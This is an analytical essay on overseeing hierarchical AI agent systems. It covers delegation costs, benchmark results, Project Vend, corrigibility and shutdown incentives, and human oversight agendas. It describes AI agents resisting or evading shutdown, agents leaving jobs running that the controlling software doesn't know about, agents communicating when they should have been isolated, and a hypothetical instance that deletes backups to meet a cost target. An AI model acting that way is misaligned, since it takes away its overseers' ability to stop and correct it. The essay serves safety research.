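A two-level system can cost less than a single agent because an agent sends its whole history to the model at every step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens. A single agent that takes 100 steps processes 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000 tokens, or about 5 million. Four instances that take 25 steps each process 1.3 million in total. The executive's own calls and model providers' discounts for repeated text reduce the saving. An executive can still lower the bill by dividing up a long job, but it raises the bill if it adds searches or attempts.

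The SWE-bench Verified scores deserve little weight. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of those 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The differences of one or two points between mini-SWE-agent, AOrchestra and PORCHESTRA would mean very little even on a sound benchmark.

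### A comparison with matched budgets

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to vary only the arrangement and hold the prompts, tools and computing budget constant. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. In the centralized arrangement, an executive gives subtasks to several instances over multiple rounds and combines their results.

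| Benchmark | Single agent | Central coordination | Relative change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
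| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The tasks themselves explain the two extremes. In a Finance-Agent task, one instance can study the news and regulation, another the company's filings, and a third the effect on operations, without waiting for one another. In PlanCraft, a single agent makes a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. The central system assigned one instance to research the recipe and another to check the inventory. The lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third instance did anything useful.

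Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. Central coordination lowered the score on all three benchmarks above 45%, though only slightly on two of them. Below 45%, the results range from the large gain in finance to the 19% loss on Terminal-Bench, so a low single-agent score doesn't guarantee that an executive will help. The rule matched the results for 15 of 16 pairings of a model with SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. But the statistical relationship behind it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing many factors at once, or after they allowed for having only six benchmarks.

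It is also doubtful that the budgets matched. The paper reports the same average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for every arrangement. It also reports that a single agent achieved 3.1 times as many successes per token as the central system, although the two succeeded almost equally often overall (46.6% and 46.3%). These claims can't both be right if they count the same tokens. If the central systems used about three times as many, the results are even less favourable to them than they appear in the table.

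The single agents also averaged only about seven turns, which is unlikely to fill a context window, so the experiment couldn't show much of the benefit of delegation on long jobs. This may explain why an executive lowered performance on Terminal-Bench here but raised it in the AOrchestra test, where every instance could take up to 50 steps. Kim and colleagues used only 20 Terminal-Bench tasks per configuration, so each score has a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way.

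#### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues found that independent agents, whose answers a program joins together, amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under central coordination. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in the agents' records, rather than the number of wrong answers. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks, central systems on 53.7% and single agents on 53.4%. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the arrangements, error amplification by itself didn't significantly predict success.

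Omissions, where an agent fails to use a fact that earlier work had established, fell the most under central coordination, from 15.8–25.2% in the baseline to 8.3%. Contradictions fell from 12.3–18.7% to 9.1%. Numerical errors fell less, from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3%. An executive that combines several results is well placed to notice when one ignores or contradicts another, but it won't notice a wrong sum unless it checks the calculation.

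A hybrid arrangement, in which the instances also talk to one another, had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments. Its rate was 12.4%, compared with 1.8% when instances talked only to the executive.

#### Where to put the stronger model

A designer on a limited budget may have to choose which level gets the better model. On BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues found that strong instances under a weak executive did better than weak instances under a strong one, in all three model families. The AOrchestra results point the other way, since replacing the executive with a small model lowered the GAIA score about twice as much as replacing Gemini 3 Flash with DeepSeek-V3.2 in the instances. But that small model had only 8 billion parameters and may have been too weak to delegate at all. It seems reasonable to make sure the executive can write a competent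 brief, then spend the rest of the budget on the instances.

### An AI manager for an AI shopkeeper

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested oversight in a very small real business. Claudius, an agent running on Claude, had been losing money on a shop in the company's San Francisco office, partly because staff talked it into discounts and free goods. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added a chief executive agent called Seymour Cash. It set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and received reports from Claudius over a chat channel. It also announced that all financial decisions needed its approval, which amounts to hands-on control over money.

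Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But the new manager, Seymour Cash, denied more than 100 requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up revenue as discounts had. Seymour Cash seems to have changed the form of the concessions more than the amount.

Anthropic concluded that the manager agent didn't help much and may have been a hindrance. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither saw a problem, and a human colleague had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The agents also sometimes messaged each other all night about "eternal transcendence", until the developers wrote stricter prompts. An executive that can message its instances freely also needs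 limits on its own token use.

The shop became more successful, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. But the developers had also introduced newer models, better search tools and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost, and staff had started to lose interest in pressing for deals. With so many changes, nobody can say what the manager contributed, and even the fall in discounts may be partly due to the inventory system.

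A fixed procedure seems to have helped more than the manager. Claudius had to check the price and delivery time of a new product with its research tools before quoting them, which made the quotes higher and more realistic. A second worker, which designed and ordered custom merchandise, also did well. Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was clearly separate from selling food and drinks.

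### How people supervise coding agents

People who supervise agents face some of the same choices as an AI executive. But people also get tired and learn from one session to the next, so their habits offer a comparison but don't predict what an executive would do.

Approving every action can become routine. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, since most of the commands are probably safe, but it shows how little hands-on control changes in practice. At that rate, a user who gets 100 prompts in a session and reads each for ten seconds would spend almost 17 minutes reading and refuse three actions.

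An AI executive doesn't get bored, but reading each step still takes work. In the earlier polling example, each check took as much work as three steps of an instance. At that rate, approving all 50 steps of a run would take as much work as 150 steps, compared with six for checking twice during the run.

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy suggests that as people gain experience, they move from approving an agent's actions to watching it work. Blockchain News reports that new users of Claude Code let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns to about 9%. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, the most trusting users let the agent work for more than 40 minutes at a time, and experienced users step in when something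 looks unusual.

Some of the increase in interruptions may come from users turning approval off rather than from greater skill. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but a user who has turned approval off has to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may give it harder tasks.

The study, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), offers another partial explanation. Claude Code's default at the time was to ask for approval of every action, so some users may have been changing a setting they never liked. Anthropic has since made auto mode, which lets the agent work for longer without asking, the default on several plans. Anthropic says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, and that users in companies who adopted it submit about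 25% more code changes. These are the vendor's own results, and the people who chose auto mode may already have been more productive.

Many of these users still watch. The developers whom Park and colleagues observed drew monitoring and waiting as separate stages of their work, and a person who turns off approval can do either. If an AI executive drops approval, a working way to interrupt becomes more important.

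### Matching the arrangement to the task

Irreversible actions still need approval in advance. Project Vend suggests that a fixed rule should decide whether to approve them where possible. For example, software can compare a price with the item's cost and block a sale at a loss, however persuasive the customer is. Some decisions need judgment, such as whether an unusual contract is legal. For these, an executive running on the same model as the instance may be a poor safeguard, and a person or a different model would be a better choice.

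The executive has less reason to watch when software can easily check the finished result and the work involves nothing irreversible. It can wait for the result, or a simple program can rerun a single agent until a result passes the check. But retrying doesn't fix every failure. In the test by Ruan and colleagues, ReAct with Gemini 3 Flash solved 49.1% of the GAIA questions in one try. Three tries solved only 66%, compared with the 87% expected if every try had the same independent chance of success on every question. Many of the failures were on questions the agent kept getting wrong, and for those an executive has to change something, such as the instructions, tools or model.

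Short tasks rarely justify an executive, as the PlanCraft example shows. Feng and colleagues grouped tasks by the fewest actions any successful run took. On both GAIA and GAIA2, PORCHESTRA's advantage was larger in the groups that needed more actions. Its relative advantage on GAIA2 was greatest when two more outside events were still to come. So an executive that can make changes during a run is most useful when the task is long and the situation is likely to change before it ends.

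When the parts of a job depend on one another, an executive has reason not to run instances in parallel, but it can still use them one at a time, as PORCHESTRA's does. In the repair job, a second instance can't write the fix while the first is still looking for the cause. Ten companies' financial reports, by contrast, can go to ten instances straight away. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can truly run in parallel than research does, and that agents weren't yet good at coordinating with one another in real time. Newer models may coordinate better, but they will still have to find the cause before writing the fix.

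The evidence on how many instances one executive should have is mixed. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from central coordination beyond five. They also estimate that, under a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four agents leave each one too little for its own reasoning. This estimate is rough because it comes from a curve fitted to the averages of very different arrangements. For example, three agents took about 11 turns when they worked independently and about 26 when they debated with each other.

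*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that, when building applications, teams of about eight agents used the fewest tokens per agent. Total token use kept rising as the team grew, so eight isn't necessarily the best number. A ninth agent is worth adding only if the faster or better result justifies the extra tokens.

These studies measure how many agents are worth using, not how many running instances an executive can watch. The more often it checks each instance, the fewer it can watch. An executive that only collects independent results can have many more instances, as long as their reports fit in its context window.

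## Relying on an instance whose actions cannot be predicted

An executive that checks its instances only now and then can't predict what they will do between checks. In the repair job, the fifth file an instance opens depends on what it found in the fourth. To predict the whole sequence, the executive would have to read the same files and run the same tests, which would mean doing the job itself. If it delegates, it needs a more general reason to rely on the instance than a prediction of each action.

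Theorists first studied this problem for machines that design smarter successors. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that an agent that could predict a smarter agent's actions in detail would already be as smart. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of MIRI call this the *Vingean principle*. *Vingean reflection* is reasoning about another agent, or one's own future self, without being able to predict its actions in detail.

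An LLM executive usually faces a milder version of this problem, because its instances often run on the same model or a weaker one. They have more information than the executive only because they have read more, and to catch up, the executive would have to do the work it meant to avoid.

### Approving all actions at once

Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose programmers couldn't foresee its moves against Garry Kasparov. But they knew how it searched through possible games, which gave them good reason to believe that it was trying to win and would do so effectively.

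An executive can approve a simpler design in the same way. Suppose an instance is to handle refunds for 500 orders, and no customer may get back more than they paid. For each order, let p be the price paid and r the total refunded so far. The software carries out a refund of amount a only if

r + a ≤ p

Every order starts with r = 0, which is within the limit. A refund that the software carries out leaves r within the limit, and a rejected refund leaves r unchanged. The requirement therefore holds after any number of actions, whatever the instance chooses. The executive has approved thousands of possible refunds without predicting any of them. Arbital's rule is that a designer should mention its successor's actions only "inside of quantifiers", meaning in statements about all actions of some kind.

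The argument holds only if the software handles one refund at a time. If a customer paid €30 and two requests for €20 arrive together, both could pass the check before either changes r. The argument also doesn't show that the refunds are right, since an instance that refuses every customer meets the requirement. Deep Blue's programmers also had grounds for expecting good moves, but there is no comparably clear account of how LLMs choose their actions, so an executive has to judge their competence mostly from past performance.

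Past performance supports only limited conclusions. If a design completes n independent test runs without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or 1% after 300 runs and 0.1% after 3,000. The formula holds only if the real job resembles the tests. NASA's Remote Agent hit a bug in flight that had not appeared in about 3,000 ground runs. The refund argument covers untested situations, so it makes sense to prove a limit on the possible damage and use test results to judge competence.

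### The formal obstacle to self-trust

It is harder to prove that an instance's own reasoning is trustworthy. The lecture notes *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* consider an agent that reasons in a formal system F and designs a successor that uses F too. Suppose the successor takes an action only after proving that it is safe. To approve this design, the agent wants to prove, for every action, that

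□S → S

where S means "this action is safe" and □S means "F proves S". This looks harmless, since it only says that F's proofs about safety are right. But by Löb's theorem, if F proves □S → S, then F also proves S. If the agent could prove the statement for every action, F would also prove that every action is safe, including deleting the customer database. So a system that doesn't already prove everything safe can't give its successor this general approval.

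*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls this the Löbian obstacle. It also describes the opposite problem, the procrastination paradox, in which an agent trusts its future selves without good reason and puts off a task forever because it can always do it later. The endless chain of instances, each handing its entire task to the next, fails in a similar way.

A stronger system can prove that F is sound, though F can't prove this itself. An executive could therefore reason in a stronger system than its instances, and the instances in a stronger one than the level below them. The systems get weaker at each level, which is a problem for a machine meant to rebuild itself indefinitely but hardly matters for an executive with a depth cap of three. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a method for repeating such reasoning to verify that a system always satisfies a safety property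 as it replaces itself.

Another way around the obstacle is to let the second agent think but not act. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) shows that the problem is then much easier, because the first agent has to approve only one particular judgement at a time. This is the formal counterpart of hands-on control. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that a system that modifies itself should have to supply a proof with each modification. Ordinary software can check a proof, usually with far less work than finding the proof took, so the executive needn't spend time on the approval. But many jobs for LLMs, such as writing a research report, have no precise statement of success to prove.

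The obstacle hardly affects present systems directly, because LLM agents don't wait for a proof before they act. MIRI already said in its announcement that real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers programs that produce revisable estimates instead. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to such programs, so they may be able to trust themselves. The obstacle matters more to theorists. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) reports that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and offers two logics that avoid this.

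### Robust delegation

Demski and Garrabrant use the term *robust delegation* for the problem of creating a more capable agent that reliably pursues its creator's goals. The creator decides what the new agent is like, but the new agent is more capable, so each has all the power in one sense. Demski and Garrabrant compare the problem to royal succession and to setting up an organisation that keeps to its purpose.

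The creator may be unable to write down exactly what it wants, which is part of the difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that wants to save the world and starts a sub-agent whose only goal is to make money. The sub-agent might propose plans that look merely profitable but would destroy the world. In a more ordinary case, an instance told to cut a company's cloud bill by 30% might delete the backups.

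Selecting the best result can widen the gap between what the executive measures and what it wants. Suppose it gives ten instances the same task and keeps the result that an evaluator scores highest. True quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator adds an independent error with the same distribution. The highest of the ten scores averages about 2.2, but the true quality of that result averages only 1.1. Selection still helps here, as long as the executive halves the score to estimate true quality.

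Picking the highest-scoring result can backfire if the evaluator overrates some results. If 2% of results are worthless but get the top score, the executive picks a worthless one 18% of the time when choosing among ten results and 64% of the time when choosing among 50. Demski and Garrabrant describe a partial remedy, *quantilization*, in which an agent chooses at random from the top fraction of its options. With 50 results, choosing at random among the five best lowers the chance of picking a worthless one to at most 20%, but the executive gives up some quality.

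However, Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this restraint would last, because an agent that quantilizes has no special reason to build new agents that quantilize. A cautious executive might therefore design instances that are not cautious.

### Instances that accept correction

The same question arises about whether an agent will accept correction. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though rational agents have a default incentive to resist. They also require that any new agents it creates be corrigible. Otherwise, a user could stop the executive while its instances carried on.

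They show how easily this requirement can fail, using an agent with a shutdown button. The agent has one goal, U_N, for normal operation and another, U_S, for when someone presses the button. If shutting down is worth too little to the agent, it has a reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button. If it is worth too much, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed. *Utility indifference* is meant to remove both incentives by adding a correction to the agent's reward after shutdown:

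f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

Here a is the agent's action before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. The correction makes the expected reward the same in both cases.

Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a construction project. Suppose software that ignores the shutdown command is very slightly quicker to write. The values below are invented.

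| Software | Value if not pressed | Value of U_S if pressed | Correction | Total if pressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores shutdown | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |
| Obeys shutdown | 99.9 | 0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |

The agent chooses the software that ignores shutdown, because the correction cancels the entire penalty of 1,000 and leaves the gain of 0.1. Soares and colleagues prove that it does so however small the gain and however large the penalty. In 2015 they knew of no utility function that met all their requirements. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) claimed to have constructed a safety layer that makes even arbitrarily advanced agents of this kind corrigible. The proof relies on a detailed model of how the agents reason.

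LLM executives don't maximise an explicit formula when they run, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But training could create a similar incentive. AOrchestra's objective, for example, has no term for keeping instances easy to stop, so training on it alone would give an executive no incentive to spend even one step on that.

Software can meet the requirement without relying on the executive's motives if it stops every instance below an agent when it stops the agent. An Erlang supervisor does this for its processes. But an instance with shell access could leave a scheduled job running that the software doesn't know about. Soares and colleagues are wary of relying on restraints for very capable systems, and think it unwise to build a system that wants to resist but can't. They also don't want an agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour no matter what it takes, because it might waste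 resources repeatedly checking that it can shut down.

A user's prohibitions also have to reach every level. The software could copy them into every specification, so that the executive doesn't have to remember to pass them on.

### Whether limits narrow what an instance notices

Suppose an agent wants caffeine and starts a subagent to get coffee. If the coffee machine is broken and the agent settles for tea, the subagent should stop. A *managed* subagent does so because it works within limits that the agent sets and can change. An *unmanaged* one is free to pursue coffee by any means it can find.

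The argument against close management is that blocking a few bad actions tends to block many useful ideas too, which gives the managed agent blind spots. It rests on informal observation and seems much stronger for some limits than for others. An instance with read-only access can still notice and report that a database is damaged, but an instance told to look only at the date parser probably won't find the wrong time zone in a settings file. The instance with the postal codes noticed its missing data only because of a remark in its brief.

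An executive can therefore limit an instance's actions tightly while letting it read and report more freely. It could ask every instance to mention anything outside its task that looks wrong. This makes reports longer, and broader read access can expose confidential material, so the executive can't allow the same freedom in every job.

The executive could also rely less on limits by choosing instances for their honesty and willingness to accept correction. But it would need good evidence of these qualities, and the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues suggest that greater capability isn't enough.

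### Agents made of agents

The theories above mostly concern one agent that builds another. In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit says he wants something closer to a "physics of agency". He leads a group that studies complex systems of humans and AIs, and he thinks AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of *hierarchical agency*, meaning agents composed of other agents.

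Companies contain departments and states contain citizens, and it is often useful to treat both the whole and its parts as agents. Kulveit wants a theory that describes both levels with the same kind of mathematical object. The theory should allow the whole and its parts to hold different beliefs and have goals about each other, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal. He compares the present to the time before game theory, when insights about conflict and cooperation were scattered across books on military strategy and gambling. He hopes the theory could eventually define precisely what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts, among other ideas. But he has no satisfactory test for when a group counts as a single agent, beyond asking whether treating it as one is useful.

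In a two-level AI system, instances that each pursue a clear goal well may still keep undoing each other's work. For example, one instance might remove slow tests to speed up a program's test suite while another adds tests to cover more of the code.

A well-aligned executive, meaning one that pursues the goals its users intend, is necessary but doesn't guarantee that the whole system behaves well. Critics object that the key question is still whether the agent at the top is aligned. Kulveit replies that the higher-level agent needn't be the more powerful one. For example, a university's tea appreciation society is a weak agent composed of its members. This doesn't help much when an executive does control its instances. Project Vend is a better answer, because its manager had sensible sales targets and still approved lenient treatment far more often than it refused it. The OpenAI agents that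 communicated when they should have been isolated also suggest that groups of instances need attention of their own.

Another objection is that the components of a mind or an AI model aren't usefully described as agents. That may be right about a single model, but it is a weak objection when the components are instances that each run their own execution loop. Critics also point out that economists and psychologists understand complex systems by combining many partial tools, without one overall formula. This objection is the most persuasive for anyone building such systems today, because the interruption theorem, the polling formula and Erlang's restart rules come from different fields, and each is useful without a general theory of agents made of agents.

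### Supervisors that share the instance's errors

An executive's approval is weaker evidence if the executive runs on the same model as the instance. Suppose an instance makes an error in 10% of its tasks, and a reviewer misses 20% of the errors it can detect. If the reviewer can detect every kind of error, 2% of tasks still contain one after the review. A second, independent review lowers this to 0.4%.

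Now suppose that half the errors come from a blind spot that the reviewer shares. After one review, 6% of tasks still contain an error, and after a second review by the same model, 5.2% do. If a different model without the blind spot does the second review instead, the figure drops to 1.2%. These rates are invented, but they show why another copy of the same reviewer may add very little.

Two earlier results are consistent with this worry. Both agents in Project Vend missed the problem with the onion contract, and in the ALFWorld pilot the same model was little help in repairing a run. A different model might have failed too, so neither result shows that the shared model was the cause.

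A supervisor can also be *lenient*, noticing a flaw but excusing it. Canale and Soulis provide a little evidence that supervisors aren't generally lenient towards agents that run on their own model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ran at least one of the agents in their simulated shop, and as a supervisor it stepped in on every failing run, including any of its own.

A fairer test would take runs with known errors from two models and have each model review both sets. Both reviewers are needed because one set may contain more obvious errors. If each model misses more errors in its own runs than the other model misses in those same runs, it is probably lenient toward its own work or makes the same mistakes when reviewing as when working. Hiding which model produced the work might reduce leniency, but it wouldn't help a reviewer that can't recognize the error.

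### Human oversight of the executive

A person or organisation still has to oversee the executive. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that reviewing actions as they happen is not enough on its own. Its main example is an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. At 40 messages an hour, reviewing each for 30 seconds would take the group head two hours and 40 minutes of an eight-hour day.

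They propose that the researcher exercise much of her control before the agent acts, by writing a *normative agenda*. It has four kinds of content, illustrated here for the secretary:

- *Purposes*, such as keeping up with correspondence, and which purpose comes first when two conflict.
- *Authorisation boundaries*, such as permission to decline meetings but not to share unpublished work outside the group.
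- *Considerations* for cases that no rule settles, such as her commitment to mentoring students.
- *Escalation triggers*, such as doubt or high stakes, that return a decision to her.

The agent then works within the agenda, and the escalation triggers let her step in while it is working. Afterwards, she inspects what it did and revises the agenda for the next round.

The hardest harms to catch are those that no single action reveals. Baum and colleagues imagine that the secretary has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full calendar. But over a week it turns away students in particular, because their requests tend to arrive at short notice. Suppose it declines 12 of 20 requests from students and 24 of 80 from other people. A random sample of ten requests would contain about two from students, far too few to show the pattern. A weekly count by group would show that it declined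 60% of students' requests and 30% of the others.

Inspection can therefore find this harm, but only if somebody groups the requests in the right way, and by then the students have lost a week of supervision. Baum and colleagues treat inspection partly as a way for the researcher to discover commitments she hadn't thought to write down. That is sensible for harms she can repair, but not for irreversible ones. In another of their examples, the secretary forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, with a plausible reason each time. If the agenda had required the researcher's approval after two recipients, software could have stopped the third email. Oversight before the action can prevent cumulative harm only if somebody thought to set a limit on the total.

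Such patterns are harder to find in a two-level system. If six instances each forward the manuscript once, no single trajectory looks unusual. The software has to keep a running total across all instances, and the researcher needs to be able to check that total without relying on the executive's summary. Baum and colleagues leave out deployments in which responsibility is spread over several agents and the people they work for, so their account doesn't settle how an executive should pass the agenda to its instances.

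They also argue that the person who delegates owes an explanation for harm within the scope of her role, even if she did nothing wrong. If she wrote a reasonable agenda and the system failed to follow it, the company that provides the system owes one too. Owing an explanation is different from deserving blame, since she may be able to justify or excuse what happened. These duties make it harder for everyone involved to shift responsibility to the AI, but they don't undo the harm.

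Baum and colleagues acknowledge that agendas and inspection records can turn into "oversight theatre", which gives an appearance of control without the substance. They think deployment of a high-risk system should wait if people can't adequately inspect or revise how it works. Their standard for real control requires the agent's behaviour to change when the agenda changes. The researcher could test this by rerunning last week's requests in a test copy, with student supervision moved to the top of the agenda. If the secretary still declines the same meetings, the researcher is not controlling it through the agenda.
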